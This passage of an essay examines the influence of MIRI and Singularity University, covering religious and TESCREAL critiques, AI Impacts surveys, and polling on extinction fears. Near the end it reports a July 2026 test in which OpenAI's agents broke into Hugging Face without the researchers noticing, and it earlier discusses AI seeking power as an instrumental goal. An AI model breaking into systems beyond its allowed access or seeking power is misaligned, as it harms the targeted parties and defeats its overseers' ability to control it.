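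The interest in AGI also had other sources. Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil, and Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since he worked in video games. DeepMind might also have found other early investors, although few in London would fund such a project.

The disagreement is about two quantities, the chance *p* that DeepMind would never have started without the Summit and Thiel, and the delay *D* to advanced AI if it hadn't. The expected speed-up is roughly *p* × *D*. That is less than four months if *p* is 30% and *D* is one year, but eighteen months if *p* is 50% and *D* is three years. OpenAI would need a separate calculation, and the two results can't simply be added, because OpenAI was partly a response to DeepMind.

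*D* is harder to guess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected, which suggests that one good laboratory can produce some results much sooner. But *D* depends on how soon somebody else would have succeeded, and Facebook was working on Go too. The auction suggests that somebody else would usually have succeeded soon afterwards. A speed-up of months seems more likely than one of several years, though nobody has good enough evidence to rule out the larger figure.

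The Institute's effect on who leads the field is easier to see. Some of Yudkowsky's readers think this effect was a gain, because without DeepMind and OpenAI the first AGI might have come from a financial firm or a company with no interest in the danger. Whether they are right depends on whether founders who worry about AI act differently from others under competition. DeepMind's attempt to secure independent oversight is not encouraging. *Book Review* calls it a complete failure and says that the committee no longer exists and that Google now sells military technology to the government. Because of their concern, the founders secured good terms in the sale, but they had no way to enforce them afterwards.

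Yudkowsky puts most of the blame on Musk. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI, which had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation. Readers who believe he has also admitted that his own work made the situation worse can recall only this remark about Musk. MIRI has admitted that its efforts failed, which is different from admitting that they helped to cause the danger. Yudkowsky's complaint about Musk is reasonable, since a single cautious project would have had less reason to hurry. But Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund, which had invested in DeepMind after Yudkowsky's introduction. Yudkowsky could not have foreseen that in 2010, and it hardly makes him responsible for what Musk did.

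Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky but now attacks him. In a lecture in September 2025, according to recordings reported by Gizmodo, he described the Antichrist of the twenty-first century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer". He expects such a figure to promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant world state. He sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation, and MIRI's proposed treaty is close to what he fears. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, Thiel warned Altman at a party in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him, that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger of AI.

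Thiel's opinions may have changed less than this suggests. When he first supported the Institute, its stated purpose was still to make the Singularity arrive sooner.

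## How scholars, critics and supporters interpret these organisations

Scholars of religion were using Christian prophecy to explain why people believe in the Singularity before Thiel used it to attack a man he had once funded. Other critics trace the two organisations' ideas to eugenics or see them as a creed for business, while supporters regard the Institute as a group of outsiders who noticed a danger early. These commentators are partly answering different questions, such as where an idea came from, whose interests it serves and whether it is true, so a reader can accept more than one interpretation. Critics often had only one of the organisations in mind, and their conclusions don't always apply to the other.

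### A religion without God

The comparison with religion began partly as a joke. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", referring to some Christians' belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, wrote that year that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features in both, which are alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) also stresses both men's certainty about the outcome, which they thought evolution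 made inevitable.

Geraci wrote a long passage about SU in the 2010 article but did not discuss the Institute. The last column below applies his questions to the Institute as it has been since about 2004.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | The Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world? | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly and die | People may build a superintelligence whose goals they don't understand |
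| What comes next? | God's new kingdom | A virtual world of machine minds | Extinction, unless people prevent it |
| How will people change? | They receive angelic bodies | They upload their minds | Cleverer or uploaded humans might solve alignment |
| What guarantees it? | God's plan | Evolution and accelerating returns | Nothing |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* explains that ancient believers found encouragement in apocalyptic prophecies during hard times because God was promising them a better world. In that sense Kurzweil is much closer to the tradition than MIRI, though MIRI sounds more apocalyptic in the everyday sense of predicting disaster. The Institute of 2000 hoped to bring about a better world, so it was also closer to the tradition than MIRI is today, though Yudkowsky's *Principles* excluded prophecy and required people to do the work themselves.

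Geraci relied mainly on books, then looked for evidence that other people had read them. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the kind of claims the books made. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books. He promoted the survey through a robotics website, so the respondents selected themselves, and people can read a book without believing it. He thought belief was more common among AI researchers, partly because Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had complained, without counting the books, that Singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

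The comparison with Japan is stronger evidence that religion shapes what people expect of machines. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In this tradition, a robot can have a place in the sacred order without anyone leaving their body. Japan had computers too, so progress in computing cannot by itself explain why Moravec and Kurzweil expected to upload themselves. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci acknowledged that scholars knew very little about the rest of the world.

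Geraci called SU the most dramatic proof of how powerful these beliefs had become. He reasoned that because SU used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, its teachers and students must presume that business success will depend on anticipating "the AI apocalypse". This doesn't follow, since students can disagree with a textbook. Visitors to the early courses also heard much more about cheap robots and genes than about transcendence. Geraci himself cites a *Popular Science* article that rejects the word "cultish" and calls the students "stunningly sane brainiacs".

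He also used a broad definition of religion, as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci and Robinson later wrote that, on this view, engineers who promote immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". The definition arguably also covers the work of anyone who writes seriously about the moral status of animals.

None of this shows that the forecasts are false, and Geraci said that his argument did not depend on whether they were. An accurate description of superhuman machines would probably sound religious too. Suppose that 90% of true forecasts of such an event would resemble an apocalypse, and 95% of false ones. The resemblance should then raise an undecided person's estimate that the forecast is false from 50% to about 51%. It matters more for how much weight to give believers' opinions. If a forecast offers people immortality,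 the fact that many clever people accept it is weaker evidence than usual that it is true. This applies more to Kurzweil's readers than to MIRI's, whose beliefs offer them little comfort, though some may enjoy feeling needed.

Geraci has doubts about the forecasts. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and that getting from a machine that answers email to a godlike one is a larger step than enthusiasts admit. The record is relevant, but applying it to Kurzweil means grouping him with prophets rather than with technology forecasters. The record for predictions of extinction is also bound to look bad, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

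The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among people who hope to defeat death through technology. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he interpreted their hopes as a product of secular life, not religion in disguise. He argued that secular people learn that science can keep extending life, but also that they will die and that the universe has no purpose for them. This interpretation fits Kurzweil and the cryonics enthusiasts among the Extropians better than MIRI, which mainly worries that everyone will die at once.

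Writers still use Geraci's scheme. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream in which technology repairs a broken world, a mortal body and a mind confined to that body.

### One name for seven ideologies

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked why so many companies want to build AGI. They argued that much of the motivation goes back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to *Time*, DAIR also studies the poorly paid workers behind AI systems, and Gebru thinks talk of sentient machines helps to hide these workers.

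TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a replacement for "a messy list of words" that the two had to keep repeating.

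Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI has no agreed definition, so engineers cannot test whether it is safe, as they can with a system built for a particular task.
2. Companies pursue it anyway because influential people share a vision of superior minds and a vast future in space.
3. That vision comes from transhumanism, which itself grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist.
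4. The eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability therefore persist in the movement. The resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while their makers talk about benefiting all humanity.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their evidence includes quotations from leading figures, those figures' emphasis on IQ, and a list of funders. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, groups the Institute, SU and the Singularity Summit under singularitarianism.

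The Extropians' list, LessWrong and Open Philanthropy's grants did connect people from several of the seven groups. The link to eugenics is less certain, because it depends on what the word covers. If eugenics includes any attempt to raise the intelligence of future people by choosing their genes, some members of these groups openly discuss it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, considers selecting embryos for intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer humans to take over alignment. If eugenics means forcing or pressuring people not to have children, the link is mostly historical, and Huxley's opinions aren't evidence of what today's transhumanists think.

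Torres calls anyone who endorses most or all of the seven ideas a "TESCREAList". Such people would be easy to find even if the ideas were unrelated. Suppose that 70% of people in some Silicon Valley circle accept each idea, and that accepting one makes nobody more likely to accept another. About 87% of them would still accept at least four of the seven. To show that the ideas form one creed, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that accepting one makes people more likely to accept the others.

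The most important objection comes from Ozy Brennan, who argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres often writes as if everyone who holds one TESCREAL belief holds them all. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also count as a TESCREAList. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be to blame for the deaths of those it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions most outsiders would find strange, for instance that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very odd. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting. The label is useful for explaining such shared assumptions to newcomers.

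Torres uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain both the billions spent on AI and the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. If the same ideas lead some people to build AGI and others to try to stop it, they cannot be the whole explanation for either, which is a serious problem for a theory of why companies build AGI. Investors' hope of profit explains the spending more directly.

Torres also worries about how longtermists treat people alive today. On a strict longtermist view, the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of future people would never be born, rather than that eight billion people would die. Torres asks what someone who holds this view would refuse to do to protect that future. Brennan replies that most people who fear AI expect it within decades, so they don't need to count future people to justify their concern. A 10% risk of death for everyone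 alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Torres and MIRI disagree mainly about facts, namely how capable AI will become and how soon.

Brennan is less reassuring about odd moral reasoning. Yudkowsky has argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers discuss many repellent cases like this, and Brennan says that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these ones. But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this.

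Torres, one of MIRI's most hostile critics, supports much the same policy as MIRI, a moratorium on AI research, and has elsewhere called for people to slow or halt technological innovation. Torres objects that Yudkowsky would enforce a moratorium with military strikes, even at some risk of nuclear war, but Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce Torres's moratorium without some threat of force.

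James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the label from the left in their 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which responded to earlier articles and talks rather than the finished paper. They shared some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the Silicon Valley elite. But they argued that each philosophy has a progressive wing which the critics ignore, and that blaming a hidden bundle of ideas resembles a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a transhumanist and so has an interest in the dispute, but he is also a counterexample to the critics' account, since he suggested at the 2007 Summit that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs. The charge of conspiracy theory is harsher than the evidence warrants, because critics can point out that a movement's members know and fund one another without claiming that they plot in secret.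 The two men were still making their case in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?*, where they discussed possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

Another reply came in *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Torres has called TESCREALism a secular religion that promises a man-made heaven. The post traces this kind of accusation to Christian arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century about whether people can bring about a golden age on Earth. If religious origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would discredit the accusation too.

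In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker based his criticism less on eugenics and more on physics and biology. He argued that technology billionaires promise implausible futures of superintelligence, endless life and space colonies, and that these promises help justify the billionaires' power. Because this argument relies on showing that the forecasts are wrong, it avoids the problem of judging ideas by their origins. His case against MIRI therefore depends on whether superintelligence is possible, and many AI researchers disagree with him about that.

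In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba groups together a smaller set of ideas. Drawing on critics of existential-risk research, he describes a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best world contains the greatest sum of well-being. He also acknowledges that neither existential-risk research nor effective altruism is uniform.

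His best evidence is Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently keeps humanity from its potential, which Bostrom linked to mature technology and expansion beyond Earth. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never left Earth would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. The term "existential risk" therefore includes a particular hope for the future, which many people who use it may not notice. MIRI's warning does not depend on that hope, however, because the machines it describes would kill everyone, whatever future people wanted.

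The TESCREAL reading describes fairly well where the Institute's people and ideas came from, but it obscures MIRI's present opposition to the companies that build AI. It only partly fits SU. SU took its name from singularitarianism and much of its optimism from transhumanism, but its lecturers gave executives little reason to think about people in the far future.

### A creed for business

Other critics focus on who can make money from the Singularity. In *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) argues that the wish for a Singularity drives the push towards general AI, and that developing AI in turn establishes the business corporation as the main authority in society. He bases this on his interpretation of what futurists and companies say about AI, which can show that the idea of a Singularity suits companies, but not that they would behave differently without it.

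David Gelles of the *Financial Times* looked at SU more directly, visiting before the first course, when it had a single office at NASA's Ames campus. In *A crash course in emerging technologies* (2009), he called it a "pseudo-academic institution" and thought it would help make its founders' ideas respectable. SU's own advertising supports the view that it was a commercial venture. Geraci reports that Diamandis promised executives "the forward looking radar they need" to see how technology might transform their industries within five to ten years.

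The British journalist Andrew Orlowski was harsher in Vance's 2010 article for *The New York Times*, an extract of which appeared in MindBlog (2010). He said the Singularity was not a great vision for society: "It is rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship." This is somewhat at odds with the complaint about turning problems into products, because people who want to escape society have no reason to sell things to those they leave behind, and SU asked its students to reach a billion people. Orlowski's remark fits Abundance360, with its rich members and its interest in longevity, better than the summer course. Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian had ruled out this kind of private escape.

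In his reply to Vance's article, Ismail accepted that it was accurate but described the course in more detail. In the coming summer, 80 students from 35 countries would spend their first week with experts on home energy, clean water, food production and consumer waste, learning what people had already tried and what had failed. They would spend half the programme on new technologies and half on team projects. He added that the curriculum gave significant time to risks. He argued that even someone who thought the more dramatic forecasts improbable should want a place to study them, because the effects would be so large if they came true.

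That is a reasonable defence of the course's seriousness. Technology enthusiasts often offer a solution before finding out why the last one failed, and SU had set aside time to find out. But one week is very short for four of the world's largest problems, and Ismail said that the teams would work on "products and services". The critics mainly claimed that SU treated social problems as openings for products, and Ismail described this as the purpose of the course.

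A company can help people by selling a product they need. Matternet's drones can carry a blood sample faster than a van, and a charity might never have developed them. But a new company can do little about problems that persist because the people who have them cannot pay or because a government has neglected them. SU's best-known projects moved towards customers in rich countries for this reason, and that move is better evidence for the critics than anything in the founders' speeches.

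Not every journalist was hostile. In 2011 Lev Grossman wrote in *Time* that people came to the Singularity for its shock value, as if to "an intellectual freak show", but stayed because they found more in it than they expected.

The Institute fits this reading much less well. Its Summit did resemble an expensive business conference by 2009. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, described technology enthusiasts at New York's 92nd Street Y listening to the founder of a search engine and an expert on anti-ageing science. Much of the Institute's money also came from technology fortunes. But it never had a product to sell except tickets, and it now asks governments to forbid the most valuable thing its donors' industry hopes to make. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, states would overrule companies, which is the opposite of what Davis describes. Grba would answer that groups studying the dangers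 of AI still help the industry by making its products sound powerful. This objection is part of the wider charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Hughes told Vance that plenty of people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked the Singularity term". Critics of Singularity University's business mostly object to what Kurzweil and Diamandis did with the term, and the Institute had sold its claim to the term by 2013.

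### An early warning

The Institute's supporters say that a few people without university posts described a real danger while most experts ignored it, and that the experts later recognised it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI similar credit in 2016, though its reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI's later research.

Established researchers had begun to discuss AI's long-term future by February 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on it at Asilomar in California. *The New York Times* reported on the panel on its front page that July. The blogger at Computational Complexity (2009) thought the report read like bad science fiction, but recognised many reasonable AI researchers among the participants. One of them, David McAllester, told him that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. It is unclear whether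 the Institute had anything to do with the panel. Good and Vinge had raised the subject long before, and professors could cite them more easily than the Institute.

Three authors then brought the warning to a wider audience. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, and Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. All three had some contact with the Institute's ideas. *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, Tegmark spoke at the 2011 Summit, and Russell's textbook had discussed Friendly AI for years.

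The influence went both ways. In 1999 Bostrom argued against Yudkowsky's early optimism about machines' goals, so the warning Bostrom later made famous was partly his own. Yudkowsky's influence on Russell is less clear. Russell proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. *Creating Friendly AI* contained a similar idea about programmers' written goals, but Russell could have reached his version from economics and statistics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from choices.

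Grba criticises all three authors. He thinks Russell assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict. He also thinks Tegmark mentions how hard it is to agree even on "kindergarten ethics" but avoids the inequalities of power that make it so hard. This is a good objection to any proposal to align an AI with "humanity", because somebody has to decide whose wishes count. But Yudkowsky had noticed the problem by 2004 and tried to deal with it through extrapolated volition. His approach works only if people's wishes turn out to agree.

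Grba's argument against Bostrom is weaker. He says scenarios like Bostrom's assume that intelligent beings inevitably try to dominate, as animals shaped by natural selection do, and replies that software built for a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Omohundro's argument about AI drives is that power is useful for almost any goal, so software could seek power without making it the ultimate purpose. A chess program, for example, takes control of the centre of the board because that helps it win.

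Grba also complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible and never explains how it would emerge. He points to scientists who think intelligence and consciousness are biological and cannot simply run on other hardware. Consciousness matters less than he suggests, since a machine could outplan people without feeling anything. His objection about how superintelligence would emerge is harder to dismiss. The Institute initially proposed a hand-written seed AI, but companies instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Anyone who credits the Institute with foresight has to separate its warning about goals from its account of how superintelligence would be built.

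SU can hardly claim to have given this particular warning. Its lecturers talked about military robots and home-made viruses, which are serious dangers, but others had raised them first.

Making a claim early also does not make it right. Yudkowsky made many bold claims in the Institute's early years, and his plan for a seed AI by 2010 failed. A group that makes twenty independent bold claims, each with a 10% chance of being true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right, and its admirers will remember that one. In the Institute's favour, it gave up most of the other claims but kept to this one for two decades, and it published its reasons, so other people could check them.

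Those reasons support two claims, one much more modest than the other. The more modest claim is that getting an advanced AI to do what its makers intend is a difficult technical problem that people should study in advance. AI companies now employ researchers to work on it, so they at least take it seriously. The stronger claim is that failing to solve it would probably kill everyone. Some of these companies' leaders signed the public statement about extinction, yet they continue to build the systems that MIRI wants governments to ban.

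## What can be measured of their effect on public discussion

Admirers who credit the Institute with an early warning and critics who accuse it of spreading a distracting panic both assume that it had a large effect. People talk about superintelligence more than they did in 2000. The Institute and SU may have spread such language, or AI may have improved so much that people would have needed it anyway. Counting how often people use a word, or how many fear extinction, can't by itself distinguish between these explanations. Evidence from before the recent progress, or from people who had no contact with either organisation, is more useful.

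### A term with one source

The clearest trace of their influence, though a small one, is the passage on Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky for the term, so they had not arrived at it independently. DeepMind did not yet exist and no AI could hold a useful conversation, so progress in AI is unlikely to have been their reason for covering the subject. Norvig had spoken at the Singularity Summit two years earlier and may have encountered the idea through it.

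How students interpreted a short passage in a book of more than a thousand pages is a separate question. Most of the vocabulary is also harder to trace. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) cites Good and Vinge for the idea of runaway self-improvement, which is older than the Institute. Counting all discussion of an intelligence explosion as the Institute's work would credit it with the work of Good and Vinge.

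### The community as a channel

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In the introduction, they describe a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Because such people end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, a fairly small community can influence all three.

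This account convincingly describes a channel of influence but doesn't measure how much influence there was. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded parallel communities, so they cannot say whether this one had more influence than, for instance, researchers who study bias in algorithms. They also treat effective altruists, longtermists and safety researchers as one community, of which the Institute was only an early member.

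Activity on the forums is also a poor guide to wider opinion. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong discusses AI risk, reports that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution. More than half of LessWrong's members work in computing.

Ahmed began the study because of the money going into this work, much of which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was paying for in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some grants bought computer science professors out of a term's teaching, and that the professors could accept the money without looking into the ideas behind it. She called the community's influence on the media and policy "extraordinarily effective". Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said in the same conversation that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend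 $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. That figure measures their effort, which may have little effect.

Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy provides a rough test of whether new money was sustaining interest in extinction. His exchange collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fund closed. Ahmed had asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later, but in 2024 she found it "bigger than ever". If new money had been the main cause, interest should have fallen in 2023, so its growth suggests that products such as ChatGPT mattered more. The test is rough because Open Philanthropy kept paying and people who had entered the field on earlier grants already had jobs in it.

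### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, which began as a project under MIRI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks how likely they think a disaster on the scale of human extinction is.

| Survey | Researchers | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of disaster |
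|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two different questions. In 2016 researchers estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction given as the example. The later figures are for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they also include outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its power.

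The response rate to the surveys of AI researchers has fallen. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a rate of 21% for the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 15% for the third. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. The replies date from December 2024, so they don't measure how researchers reacted to later systems. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to.

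Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the wording of the questions promotes the idea of extinction. Others suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to these doubts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed believers did not produce the figure.

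This makes it unlikely that the Institute's readers account for the result. The other researchers may still not have had a firm opinion, because someone who has hardly considered a question may write 5% to mean "small". When another team asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be right, since people can think a disaster is possible without thinking about it often.

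The median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, although in that time the safety community had grown, ChatGPT had appeared and company heads had signed the statement on extinction. It then doubled to 10%, but a small shift in answers can double the median. People like round numbers, so it jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023 between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording, and in 2024 about 51% did. Samples also differ. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 with a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

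The expected date moved much more, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The obvious reason is progress in AI. The Institute's main argument was about machines' goals, and accepting it is no reason to expect such machines twelve years sooner. The exact dates deserve little trust, however. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for a question that sounds nearly the same.

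AI Impacts also influenced the discussion by surveying researchers for an estimate of the existential risk from AI. Its first paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, and other researchers have reused its question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of it to an audience at Harvard, whose average estimate before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their estimate does not indicate general opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. These models learn from text that quotes the surveys, so some of them may be repeating the researchers' answer.

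### What the public and the press say

In 2015, years before ChatGPT's release, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, about two months after the release, the share was 55%. The Institute was little known to the public in 2015, so most of the 44% probably got the idea elsewhere. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, most of the experts thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction. One also mentioned Tegmark's and Bostrom's books and their "wonderful stories", so the Institute's circle had some indirect influence on how educated people pictured AI.

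Later polls asked different questions. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, in which more than half of Americans were concerned about AI's existential threat. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. The first survey measured concern and the second measured perceived likelihood, so the figures do not form a trend. They suggest that about half of Americans will agree with some version of the fear when a pollster raises it.

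Agreeing with a pollster takes little commitment. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that 85% of people in the YouGov poll who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that messages about extinction had not led to sustained public action. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when they dealt with subjects closer to daily life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings are awkward for MIRI, which now relies on the public to press governments for a halt.

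Researchers can also count words in newspapers. Roe and Perkins studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023, so their study doesn't cover what newspapers printed before ChatGPT existed. A count over twenty years could show when journalists began to write about superintelligence, but not whether they picked up the word from Bostrom, a company's press release or a MIRI talk.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

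Many critics think talk of extinction has done harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination, false information and lost jobs. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had this worry before ChatGPT was released. It became more pressing in 2023, when politicians in Washington, London and Brussels took up the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges large risks, discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

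Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures including how capable AI was of causing them and how serious they would be.

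Headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

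The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both. AI researchers seem to as well. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

But participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. They also worry about people with limited time and money. A senator who has one afternoon for a hearing on AI has to leave something out, even if he cares about everything. Ahmed makes this version of the complaint when she says that policymakers who spend time on speculative risks have less for problems with solutions they could test now. Checking this would mean comparing what legislatures, funders and editors did before and after they took up extinction, not just asking newspaper readers how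 worried they are.

### The words in 2026

By 2026 people with far more power than either organisation were using their vocabulary. Musk said in January that the Singularity had begun, and Altman made a similar remark on a podcast later in the year. Neither man defined the term, so Marcus tested several meanings. If it means technology beyond human control, he argued, it has not begun, because people can still switch AI off. If it means merging with machines, as Kurzweil expects, that has plainly not happened either. To test whether AI had become Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten difficult tasks from an earlier bet and thought that AI could do two at most.

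The last two tests seem fair, but the first is weaker. Marcus dismisses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because a person had started the test and a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. But the OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know about the break-in at the time, so they could not have responded by switching the agents off.

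Few researchers seem to agree with the two executives. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, and 22% thought artificial general intelligence did.

Executives who announce the Singularity as good news are using the word in roughly the sense SU taught. Marcus names Peter Diamandis, alongside Musk, as someone who keeps promising an age of abundance, so one of SU's founders is still spreading the idea himself. We don't know whether SU's courses also helped spread it, because nobody has recorded what participants later told other people about AI. Kurzweil's books reached many more people than the courses did.

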